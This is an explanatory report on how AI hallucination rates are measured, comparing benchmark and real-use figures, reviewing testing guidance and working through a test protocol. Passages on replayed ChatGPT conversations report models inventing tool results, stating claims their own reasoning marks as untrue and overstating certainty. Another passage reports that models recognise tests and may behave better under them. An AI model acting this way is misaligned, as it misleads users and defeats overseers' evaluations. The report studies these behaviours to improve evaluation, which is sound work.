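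The count of bad filings is also incomplete. A case enters Charlotin's database only if someone noticed the fabrication and the court addressed it in a decision. If courts catch one in ten, the true rates are ten times those given above. The database probably misses an even larger share of citations to real cases that don't support the argument, which Magesh and Surani also count as hallucinations.

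A growing list of court filings with invented citations doesn't show that AI tools are getting worse. If recorded cases tripled while the use of AI in filings grew fivefold, the rate per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by 40%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, which would lengthen the list even if nothing else changed.

A person also handles each filing before it reaches the court. If a tool invents ten cases and the lawyer removes them all, the database has no record of them. The database therefore reflects how carefully people check as well as how often the tools hallucinate.

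Individual cases can show how a failure happened. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, a retired judge acting for the court found in 2025 that about nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases didn't exist. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. One lawyer had used Google Gemini and two Thomson Reuters products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, to produce an outline, which he sent to colleagues at another firm. They put the material into the brief without knowing it came from AI, and nobody at either firm checked the citations.

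The case shows that access to specialist legal software doesn't prevent the error, though it remains unclear which of the three tools invented the cases. The person relying on the text also didn't know that a machine had written it, a condition that none of the audits above tested. The one-third error rate in that brief can't be applied to other briefs, because the court examined this one only after becoming suspicious of its citations. Estimating a general rate would require a random sample of AI-assisted filings or of the chatbot conversations behind them. Only the companies that run the chatbots can sample those conversations, and some have begun to measure errors in their own traffic.

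## Whether laboratory results predict results in use

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for prompts typical of ChatGPT use. Other tests of the same model gave very different rates, and comparing the results helps show what a laboratory test can predict.

### One model, many hallucination rates

The table covers GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. The last row comes from Fan and colleagues' test of conversations in which the model had to cite sources, and the other rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

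| Questions | Web search | What the rate counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (two sets) | On | Wrong claims | 0.7% and 0.8% |
| FActScore | On | Wrong claims | 1.0% |
| LongFact (two sets) | Off | Wrong claims | 1.1% and 1.4% |
| FActScore | Off | Wrong claims | 3.7% |
| Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | On | Wrong claims | 4.5% |
| Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | On | Responses with a major error | 4.8% |
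| SimpleQA | Off | Questions answered wrongly | 40% |
| Law, research, medicine and programming | Off | Claims without a valid supporting citation; for programming, responses with invented code | 64.8% |

The highest rate is more than 90 times the lowest. The rate for the ChatGPT prompts falls in between, so LongFact would have underestimated errors in ordinary use, and Fan and colleagues' benchmark would have greatly overestimated them.

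Much of the spread probably comes from how difficult the questions are. Most questions in LongFact and FActScore are about well-documented subjects, whereas Fan and colleagues looked for facts that rarely appear in training data. Even within their benchmark, GPT-5-thinking's hallucination rate ranged from 41.2% on programming questions to 87.3% on research questions.

Search explains less of the difference. It cut the FActScore rate from 3.7% to 1.0% on the same prompts. Fan and colleagues didn't test GPT-5-thinking with search, but search lowered the average rate of its successor by 29%. A similar cut would lower GPT-5-thinking's rate from 64.8% to about 46%, still ten times the rate of wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts.

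Similar error rates can mean different things if one counts claims and the other counts responses. On the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI counted an average of 7.2 correct claims per response, so a 4.5% error rate per claim implies about 34 wrong claims in every 100 responses. Only about five of those 100 responses contained a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor, or a few responses must have contained many of them.

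The graders also applied different rules. Fan and colleagues' grader fails a true claim if its citation is wrong. For LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each response and checked them online in batches of ten, without requiring citations. For the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI used a grader with web access that agreed with people on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than people did.

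The 75% agreement between the grader and people is hard to apply to the 4.5% error rate. If the grader had flagged only 4.5% of the claims in the check, 25% disagreement would mean that people rejected at least another 20% that the grader accepted, and so found more errors than it did. The check probably used claims that were wrong unusually often, so it doesn't show how often the grader flags correct claims in typical responses. If the grader flagged just 2% of correct claims, these false alarms would make up over 40% of the reported errors.

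A later measurement of the same model suggests that such details matter. The news site Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, GPT-5-thinking made errors in 1.1% of its claims and major errors in 7.3% of its responses, again on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. The error rate for claims is about a quarter of the 2025 figure, but the rate for responses is about 50% higher. A simple improvement in the model wouldn't lower one rate and raise the other, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the grading.

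### Prompts that users flagged

OpenAI's more recent system cards use a harder set of prompts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) draw on conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. The new model answers the same prompts, and OpenAI counts how many responses contain any error and how many repeat the one the user reported.

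GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. Each was also significantly less likely than its predecessor to repeat a reported error. Astra's gains were largest at very low reasoning settings.

Both cards warn that these prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. Suppose a model makes errors in 50 of 1,000 conversations and users report ten of those errors. If a new model gets four of those ten conversations wrong, its error rate on the reported set is 40%, whether it gets 20 or 100 of the other 990 wrong.

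Choosing prompts by past failures can also exaggerate progress, because some errors happen by chance. If the old model would answer 30 of 100 reported questions correctly on a second attempt, an equally good new model would appear to have fixed 30 errors unless the tester also reran the old model. Even with a rerun, the set leaves out questions that only the new model gets wrong. Counting repeated errors adds a further bias, because a model that makes just as many mistakes, but different ones, will score well.

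Users can report only the errors they notice. Someone who believes an invented citation won't flag it, so the set probably contains too few of the most convincing hallucinations.

The settings behind a published score may also differ from those people use. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that its evaluation scores were the highest achieved at any reasoning effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI doesn't always properly explain in the system card how it ran its evaluations.

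### Replaying real conversations before release

A more direct way to predict how a new model will behave in use is to run it on real conversations before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. They took a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, each with everything that came before it.
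2. The new model wrote the next response.
3. AI graders counted 20 types of misbehaviour in the responses.
4. After the model's release, the same graders counted the same types in its real traffic.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. Three of the 20 types are close to hallucination, and the table gives their rates per 100,000 responses.

| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
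| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misreporting or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |

The forecast for invented tool results was nearly exact, even though the rate tripled. The other two forecasts were worse than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that the rate of statements that the model's reasoning marked as untrue would halve, but it rose by a fifth.

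That category, which Williams and colleagues call "fabricated facts", is much narrower than hallucination. It excludes ordinary mistakes, in which the model's reasoning shows no sign of a problem, so 322 in 100,000 is not ChatGPT's overall hallucination rate. OpenAI also says the grader for this category has lower precision than its other graders.

Across all types of misbehaviour and three of the models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because common types of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used unchanged as the prediction.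 Williams and colleagues had preregistered a test of this comparison, and it showed no overall advantage for the simulation.

OpenAI also keeps sets of real prompts that made earlier models produce disallowed content, such as harassment. The simulation predicted changes in the rate of such content better than these prompts did. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the prompts seven times, which is about what one would expect by chance. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times. These cases don't concern hallucination, but the prompts resemble the user-flagged set in that both were selected for past failures.

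The worst forecasts were wrong mainly because the simulated software differed from the real software. One forecast was 21 times too low. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, some rates still differed from those in real traffic, even though the model and the prompts were the same. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

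### What changes between a test and use

People using AI systems ask different questions from those in tests. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions (2025)* argues that the questions researchers collect are simpler and more uniform than the ones users write. Users' inputs may also be longer. In Roig's experiment, described earlier, GLM 4.6 invented answers about five times as often at 200,000 tokens as at 128,000. Even tests that replay conversations can miss these longer inputs. For example, Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, as well as those from business accounts and the developer interface.

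The documents available to the model can change too. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives laboratory and field figures for the same kind of task, answering questions from Korean financial documents. In the laboratory, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 404 questions using a controlled set of passages. GPT-4o contradicted the passages, added unsupported material or missed the point in 3.5% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 5.2%.

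At a working financial service, human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty. Experts inspected 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If those 434 were typical of the flagged answers, about 21.9% of all the answers were hallucinations. This figure includes wrongful refusals and answers given when the passages didn't contain the information. Without these, it falls to about 14.5%, roughly three to four times the laboratory rates.

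Including refusals in the laboratory figures as well raises GPT-4o's rate to 53%, because it refused 186 questions that the passages could answer, and Gemini's to 17%. The laboratory result could therefore be well above or well below the field result, depending on the model and on whether refusals count. The service may also run a different model, and its search step can fetch the wrong passages, a problem that Cho and colleagues deliberately excluded from the laboratory test.

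A product's name may cover several models. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI used a router to send each question to either a fast model or the reasoning model, and smaller versions took over when a user reached the usage limit. On ChatGPT prompts, the fast model got 9.6% of its claims wrong, compared with 4.5% for the reasoning model. The error rate a user encountered therefore depended on how the router assigned questions, which OpenAI could change at any time.

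Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical type of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated its standing instructions during these periods, and users' questions also changed, so the study can't separate the causes. A test on a single day would miss this weekly variation.

Users also ask follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in later turns in three of their four subjects, but Williams and colleagues' early experiments found no real benefit from simulating several turns. These results are compatible because a replayed conversation, unlike a set of isolated questions, already includes the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier answers.

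Models can also often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or a test. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations. The test records often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

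A model that recognises a test of misconduct might behave better during it. It is less clear that recognising a test affects factual errors, since it doesn't give the model a date it doesn't know, although it could make the model more or less willing to guess. A tester could check by asking the same question in exam form and in the middle of an ordinary conversation.

### Reweighting by use profile

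A tester can correct for a different mix of questions if the test reports a separate rate for each condition. If *w* is a condition's share of real use and *r* is the hallucination rate under it, then

rate in use = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose a system gives a wrong answer to 2% of questions about short documents and 12% of questions about long ones. If 90% of a test's questions are about short documents and 10% are about long ones, the error rate on the test is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If a company's staff ask 40% of their questions about short documents and 60% about long ones, the error rate in use is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%.

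Reweighting makes the result less precise when the test had few questions on a condition that is common in use. If the test had 1,000 questions, 100 of them about long documents, the 3% figure would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the reweighted 8% would have a margin of nearly four. A new test with 400 questions on short documents and 600 on long ones would reduce the reweighted figure's margin to less than two points.

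The shares must be measured in the same unit as the rates. Suppose the 2% and 12% are rates per claim, and an answer about a short document contains five claims while one about a long document contains 15. If 60% of answers are about long documents, those answers contain 82% of the claims, and the rate in use is about 10% of claims.

Reweighting can't estimate the error rate for a condition that nobody tested. If a tenth of the company's questions concern scanned documents, and the error rate on the rest is 8%, the overall rate could be anything from 7.2% to 17.2%. The tester needs to report that range or test the system on some scanned documents.

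The method also fails when the hallucination rate varies within a condition. "Long" may mean 30,000 tokens in the test and 150,000 in use, or the long documents in the test may be plain reports while the company's are contracts full of tables. Narrower categories help, but each one needs enough questions, and the tester must know how often conditions occur together. A tester who knows only that 60% of the documents are long and that half the questions use web search can't tell how many long documents come with a search.

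GPT-5's router creates a similar problem. OpenAI measured the published rates, 4.5% for the reasoning model and 9.6% for the other model, on typical ChatGPT prompts. A router that works well will send harder questions to the reasoning model, so neither rate would fit the questions each model receives in use. If a fifth of the questions go to the reasoning model, weighting the published rates gives about 8.6%, but the rate in use could differ.

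### Subject matter and detector thresholds

Hallucination rates can differ much more between domains than in the example of short and long documents. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested 600 answers from four small models, 200 in each of three domains, and found that hallucination rates varied 37-fold between domains. A gap of that size could mean 93% in one domain and 2.5% in another. A test split evenly between those two would give an overall rate of about 48%, which is no use to someone who works in only one of them. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so larger ones might show a smaller gap.

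Domain differences also affect companies that use a detector to warn customers about doubtful answers. The grader from the earlier worked example catches 85% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims. More than 99% of its flags are correct if 93% of claims are hallucinations, but only about 30% are correct if 2.5% of claims are hallucinations, and customers may then learn to ignore the flags.

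Most detectors produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which an answer triggers a warning. A low threshold makes sense in the first domain because nearly every warning will be right, but in the second it would mostly flag good answers. A company that chooses its threshold on one mix of subjects should check it again before using it on another.

A new threshold would not be enough to fix three of the six detectors in Cherif's study, because they tended to give correct answers higher suspicion scores than wrong ones. The best of the six, which asks the model to assess its own answer, had an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

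The errors used to develop a detector may also differ from those that occur in use, since planted errors can carry the traces mentioned earlier. To avoid such traces, Marín (2026) had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory for *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*. He expects detectors that compare the meanings of questions and answers to miss mistakes such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, because "Sydney" fits the question as well as "Canberra" does.

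### Do rankings transfer better than rates?

OpenAI's 2025 figures suggest that two models may rank differently in use than in laboratory tests. This matters to a buyer who only wants the better of the two, because that buyer needs a correct ranking but not an accurate hallucination rate.

| Model | LongFact (specific people, places and things), no search | FActScore, no search | ChatGPT prompts, with search |
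| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.4% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5-main (the fast model) | 1.3% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| o3 | 7.9% | 24.2% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 5.6% | 12.9% |

GPT-4o had the lowest rate of wrong claims on LongFact and the highest on ChatGPT prompts. Search could account for part of the reversal, because o3 improved a great deal with it on the benchmarks. When both tests allowed search, GPT-5-thinking beat o3 on each. According to OpenAI's figures, o3's average rate was about six times GPT-5-thinking's on LongFact and FActScore but less than three times on ChatGPT prompts, so a tester couldn't have predicted the ChatGPT rates by multiplying the benchmark rates by a fixed number.

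Rankings can also reverse when only the mix of short and long documents changes. Suppose a rival to the system in the reweighting example has an error rate of 4% on short documents and 7% on long ones. The rival has a higher overall error rate on the original test (4.3% against 3%) but a lower one in the company's use (5.8% against 8%). It is the better choice whenever long documents make up more than about 29% of use.

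In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. For each type of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their rates on WildChat and by their rates in real ChatGPT use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order. In a similar comparison, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat results correctly indicated which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

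The forecasts of rates were even less precise. For 95% of them, the actual rate was within a factor of about 11, so a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000 could mean anywhere from roughly one case to 110. The errors were much larger for six types of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents and tools, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. WildChat has few long or complex tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained only one or two user messages.

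Laboratory rankings thus predicted rankings in use somewhat, but not well enough to tell two similar models apart. The evidence is also indirect, because neither study of replayed conversations counted ordinary factual mistakes.

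## What official guidance asks for, and a test protocol worked through

The most detailed official instructions for testing whether an application hallucinates come from Singapore. Guidance from other bodies mostly concerns AI testing in general. The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to be accurate but does not prescribe how to measure accuracy. A company that wants to test its assistant has to combine advice from several documents, some of them still drafts.

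### Singapore's starter kit

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. It is for companies about to launch an application built on a language model. The first of its five risks is hallucination and inaccuracy. IMDA's definition includes errors about the world (factuality) and errors about a particular source (faithfulness).

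IMDA recommends testing whether an application correctly answers questions within its subject and declines those outside it. A shop's chatbot should give the correct refund policy for a television but shouldn't discuss whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes. Questions near the boundary are harder, so IMDA suggests asking a flight-booking assistant to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket.

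For long answers, the tester splits the text into claims and calculates precision, as in FActScore. IMDA adds *completeness*, the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer.

Suppose a full answer about returning a pair of headphones needs five claims. The chatbot makes four, one of which gives the wrong deadline. Its precision is 75% and its completeness is 60%. The 25% hallucination rate wouldn't show that the chatbot also left out who pays the postage.

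If the results are poor, IMDA advises testing the parts of the system separately. It compares an assistant that retrieves documents to a student in an open-book exam, who may turn to the wrong chapter or misread the right one. Separate tests are also useful when the answers are right, because an assistant can retrieve irrelevant documents and still answer correctly by luck, then get a later answer wrong.

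KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, uses a company's own documents to test whether a model makes up answers. It writes questions from the documents, removes the information needed to answer one of them, and checks whether the model answers anyway.

IMDA leaves the pass mark to each organisation but advises setting it before the test, so that nobody can move it to suit the result. A company might require the application to do as well as its previous version, or as well as the people who used to do the job. For the most serious harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", where a single failure means the application does not pass.

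### Other guidance and its status

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has drafted AI 800-2, a guide to benchmark testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as preliminary advice for people who evaluate language models and agents. The draft's recommendations include defining an objective, choosing a benchmark that meets it, documenting the settings, estimating the uncertainty and qualifying any claims.

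Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. In Princeton's tests of 14 leading models, with five runs per task, reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

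*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more practical detail. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The document advises independent testers to try out prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, to check AI graders against human judgements, and to record the model version, provider and settings. It also warns that answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests.

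The document doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A hallucination rate partly measures this, because it depends on how readily the model guesses as well as on its knowledge. The document also leaves out how to design new tests and interpret results, which are the hardest parts for a company testing a model on its own material.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) proposes a four-stage method for organisations that need their own test. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A system goes through several events, as in an athletics competition, and each event produces data on something the organisation wants to measure.

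NIST has also begun to run its own tests, in a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), experts contribute unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The overview lists three image-based tests so far, on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking variants in the human genome and recognising emergencies. None is about hallucination. NIST plans to add language tasks.

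The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI. A finished part from 2025 gives a general overview, while part 8, the proposal from Singapore mentioned earlier, covers systems that turn text prompts into text. According to ISO's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, part 8 will contain both requirements and guidance, and will cover red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the interpretation of results. *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, from the German standards body DIN, gives September 2025 as the start of the work, but Digital Policy Alert's *International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems* (2026) dates Singapore's proposal to 20 April 2026, which may be the date of the public announcement.

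Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding rule among these. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare that level and the metric in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't set a minimum level or mention hallucination, and most office assistants aren't high-risk systems. The EU's separate code of practice for developers of general-purpose models is more relevant to testers because, as the International Network notes, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

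| Document | Status | Hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDA's starter kit | Version 1.0, January 2026; voluntary | One of five risks |
| NIST AI 800-2, benchmark practice | Draft of 30 January 2026; comments closed on 31 March; the International Network still cited the draft in July | General advice on benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-3, statistics | Published in February 2026 | General advice on measuring accuracy |
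| NIST AI 200-2, tailored tests | Draft of 7 August 2026; comments closed on 6 October | General method |
| NIST's AITE programme | Open since July 2026; voluntary | No test yet |
| International Network's best practice | July 2026 | General advice on automated tests |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Under development | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law since 2024; due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest for many of them | Covered only by the general duty of accuracy |

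### Variation between questions and between runs

A model may get a question wrong every time or only occasionally. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) shows how to measure these two sources of error separately.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, gives an example from the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading a small table about penguins and judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the penguin task, some questions were much harder than others, but the models tended to get the same result each time they answered a given question. On the logic task, the questions differed less in difficulty, but the models were less consistent from run to run.

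Keller and colleagues define *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the exact questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all similar questions. If customers always ask the same 40 questions, a company needs only benchmark accuracy, and it can measure that as precisely as it likes by running those 40 repeatedly. If the 40 questions stand for thousands of others, the company needs generalized accuracy, and repeated runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

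Suppose each question has its own probability of producing a hallucination. Let *B* be the variance of those probabilities between questions, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same question. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each,

squared standard error for these exact questions = *W*/(*nk*)

squared standard error for all similar questions = (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*

For an average hallucination rate *r*, *B* and *W* add up to *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.0475 at a rate of 5%. The table gives 95% margins of error in percentage points, on the assumption that 40% of that sum comes from differences between questions.

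| Design | Answers | Margin for these exact questions | Margin for all similar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 questions, one run | 400 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 400 questions, five runs | 2,000 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 questions, one run | 2,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

A tester with a budget of 2,000 answers who wants to know about questions in general should therefore write more questions rather than repeat a few. But a tester who runs every question only once can't separate *B* from *W*, and so can't tell whether the system is unreliable on everything or very poor on a few subjects. The sensible compromise is to run most questions once and a sample of them several times. Five runs may be enough for that sample, since *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) found that, with a suitable statistical model, estimates from five runs per task closely tracked those from 80.

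Keller and colleagues also use a statistical model that estimates each AI system's capability and each question's difficulty. On data from 22 leading AI systems, it gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, though it relies on more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also help find faulty questions. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' ratings were a poor guide to how difficult the questions were for the AI systems.

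### A common test or a tailored one

AITE tests every model with the same data and metrics, whereas AI 200-2 helps each organisation design its own test. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), contrasts the tailored approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST supports both approaches, but a buyer with a limited budget may have to choose between them.

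Using the same test makes it possible to compare suppliers' hallucination rates. If two suppliers write their own questions, one may report a rate of 3% and the other 8% only because the first chose easier questions. Suppliers also have an incentive to choose easy ones.

But a common test may not predict how a system performs on a particular job, since hallucination rates and even the rankings of systems change with the subject. Errors also have different consequences in different jobs. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which draws on a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms, notes that a clinical application can tolerate fewer errors than a customer service chatbot. Norman and colleagues add that AI researchers can't write good tests for fields they don't know, because they don't know which mistakes matter.

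Norman and colleagues accept that tailored tests are expensive, since specialists often charge several hundred dollars an hour and questions for one field seldom help in another. They argue that this is little compared with the cost of training a model, that many teams can share the questions, and that the questions stay useful until the law or the science changes. They don't expect the market to supply enough questions, because a company that pays for them and publishes them also helps its competitors. These arguments are persuasive for medicine and tax law, but weaker for one company's product manuals, because no other company needs those questions and the manuals may change every few months.

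The International Network advises testers who want to compare models to always score the answers in the same way, but says they may vary the prompts and settings to suit the purpose. Hallucination tests could follow a similar approach. A standard could fix the definitions, the unit, the checks on the grader and the form of the report, while people who know the job choose the questions. Two companies' hallucination rates still wouldn't be directly comparable, but readers could see why they differed.

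### Open or sealed questions

Norman and colleagues want testers to publish their questions, code and scores so that anyone can check and repeat the work. They also argue that developers need good tests to use in private, because otherwise they will keep trying new versions on the public leaderboard. They cite a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined.

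NIST keeps AITE's data secret. The main reason for secrecy is to prevent contamination, which happens when developers train on the test questions. Secrecy also lets a hospital or a company contribute records that it couldn't publish. Norman and colleagues don't address contamination in any of their replies to their critics.

Secrecy doesn't stop the kind of abuse seen in 2015, though. Suppose a developer submits 200 versions of a model, each with a true hallucination rate of 5%, to a sealed test of 1,825 questions. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 3.6% by luck. The organiser has to limit the number of submissions or disclose how many there were.

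Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find, and outsiders can't correct a sealed test. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a public test of customer service agents, made agents look overconfident when they were confident and right. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own success improved.

With Roig's method, described earlier, testers can avoid the choice for some document-based tests by publishing the program that generates documents and questions, then running it with a new random seed. Experts can't produce new questions as easily, so a reasonable compromise for theirs is to publish a sample, seal the rest for a fixed period and then publish those too.

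A high score in one setting may not carry over to another, whichever approach a tester takes. NIST's *FAQs* warns against expecting similar AITE results on new data and tasks.

### Defining the error

The following example works through a full protocol for an imaginary lift maintenance company whose assistant answers engineers' questions from service manuals. All the company's figures are invented. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a real test of this kind, which the testing firm carried out for Singapore Airlines.

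The company first decides what counts as true. The manuals in force are the reference, a newer edition takes precedence over an older one, and both take precedence over anything the model learned in training. An answer counts as a hallucination if it presents as fact at least one claim that the current manuals don't support.

The company should accept some consequences of this definition in advance. If the search step fetches an old manual and the model repeats it accurately, the answer fails, because the company is testing the whole system. A true statement from the model's memory also fails, because the engineer has no page to check it against, but graders record such statements separately. Graders count "I can't find that in the manuals" as an abstention.

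The company then writes down its pass mark. It will accept a hallucination rate of up to 7% in ordinary use and up to 10% in any one condition. For questions about how much weight a lift can carry, it will accept no hallucinations in the test.

### Choosing and crossing the conditions

Two employees read 1,000 questions from a trial of the assistant. Of these, 40% require several manuals at once, totalling about 150,000 tokens, and the rest require one manual of about 20,000 tokens. In 20% of the questions the engineer assumes something false, for instance by asking, "The brake gap is 0.5 mm, isn't it?" when the manual gives 0.3 mm. About 10% of the questions have no answer in the manuals.

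The company crosses length with false assumptions to get four conditions and tests 500 questions in each, of which 400 have answers and 100 are fabrication probes. For some probes, testers remove the passage that contains the answer, as KnowOrNot does, and make sure that the answer doesn't appear on any other page. Other probes are about parts that don't exist. Probes make up a larger share of the test than of real use because matching real use would give only 50 per condition, too few for a useful rate. The company reweights the results to correct for this.

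Testers assign the 2,000 questions to the conditions at random, so that one condition doesn't get the harder ones. They could instead put the same 500 questions through all four conditions. That would compare the conditions more precisely, but testers would learn less about how the system handles questions engineers haven't asked yet.

The company keeps another 200 questions for adjusting the assistant's instructions. If it adjusted them on the main 2,000, it would probably choose the wording that happened to suit those questions and report a rate that was too low.

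### How many questions

For independent items, the number needed to estimate a rate *r* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*²

With a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.8416 × 0.0475/0.0001, or about 1,825 items. Halving the margin requires four times as many, about 7,300. The tester has to estimate the rate beforehand, usually from a small trial. If the rate turns out to be 10%, a one-point margin requires about 3,460 items.

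IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. If the true hallucination rate is 5%, 200 prompts give a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is enough to find serious faults with little effort, but not to distinguish a system with a 4% rate from one with a 6% rate.

The formula assumes that each item tells the tester something new. Claims from the same answer often don't. If the assistant opens the wrong manual, it may get the brake gap, the bolt size and the oil type wrong all at once. With *c* claims per answer and a correlation *ρ* between them, the tester must multiply the number of claims by

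1 + (*c* − 1)*ρ*

If each answer contains five claims and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.3, the required number of claims is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The tester then needs 1,825 × 2.2 = 4,015 claims, or 803 answers. If the claims were independent, 365 answers would be enough.

The lift company avoids this problem by counting whole answers, but questions about the same manual can resemble each other too. If it wrote 100 questions about each of 20 manuals, a correlation of 0.02 would almost triple the number of questions required. With four questions about each of 500 manuals, the same correlation would raise the number by only 6%. Testers often write many questions from a few convenient documents, and the published margin of error rarely allows for this correlation.

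### Running and grading the test

The assistant answers all 2,000 questions once. The company then picks 100 questions at random from each condition and runs them four more times, which gives five answers to each of 400 questions. Of these 2,000 answers, 170 (8.5%) contain a hallucination. They come from 64 of the 400 questions (16%), and 14 of those questions produce a hallucination all five times.

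The 14 persistent failures probably have identifiable causes, such as a missing page or a badly scanned table. The other 50 are intermittent, so the company can't just list them and warn engineers. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of abstaining when two answers disagree might catch more of these.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a similar design, crossing web search with another condition and running each prompt several times. Its statistical model gave each prompt its own baseline, so that repeated answers to one prompt didn't count as independent evidence. The model also tested whether the effect of search depended on the other condition.

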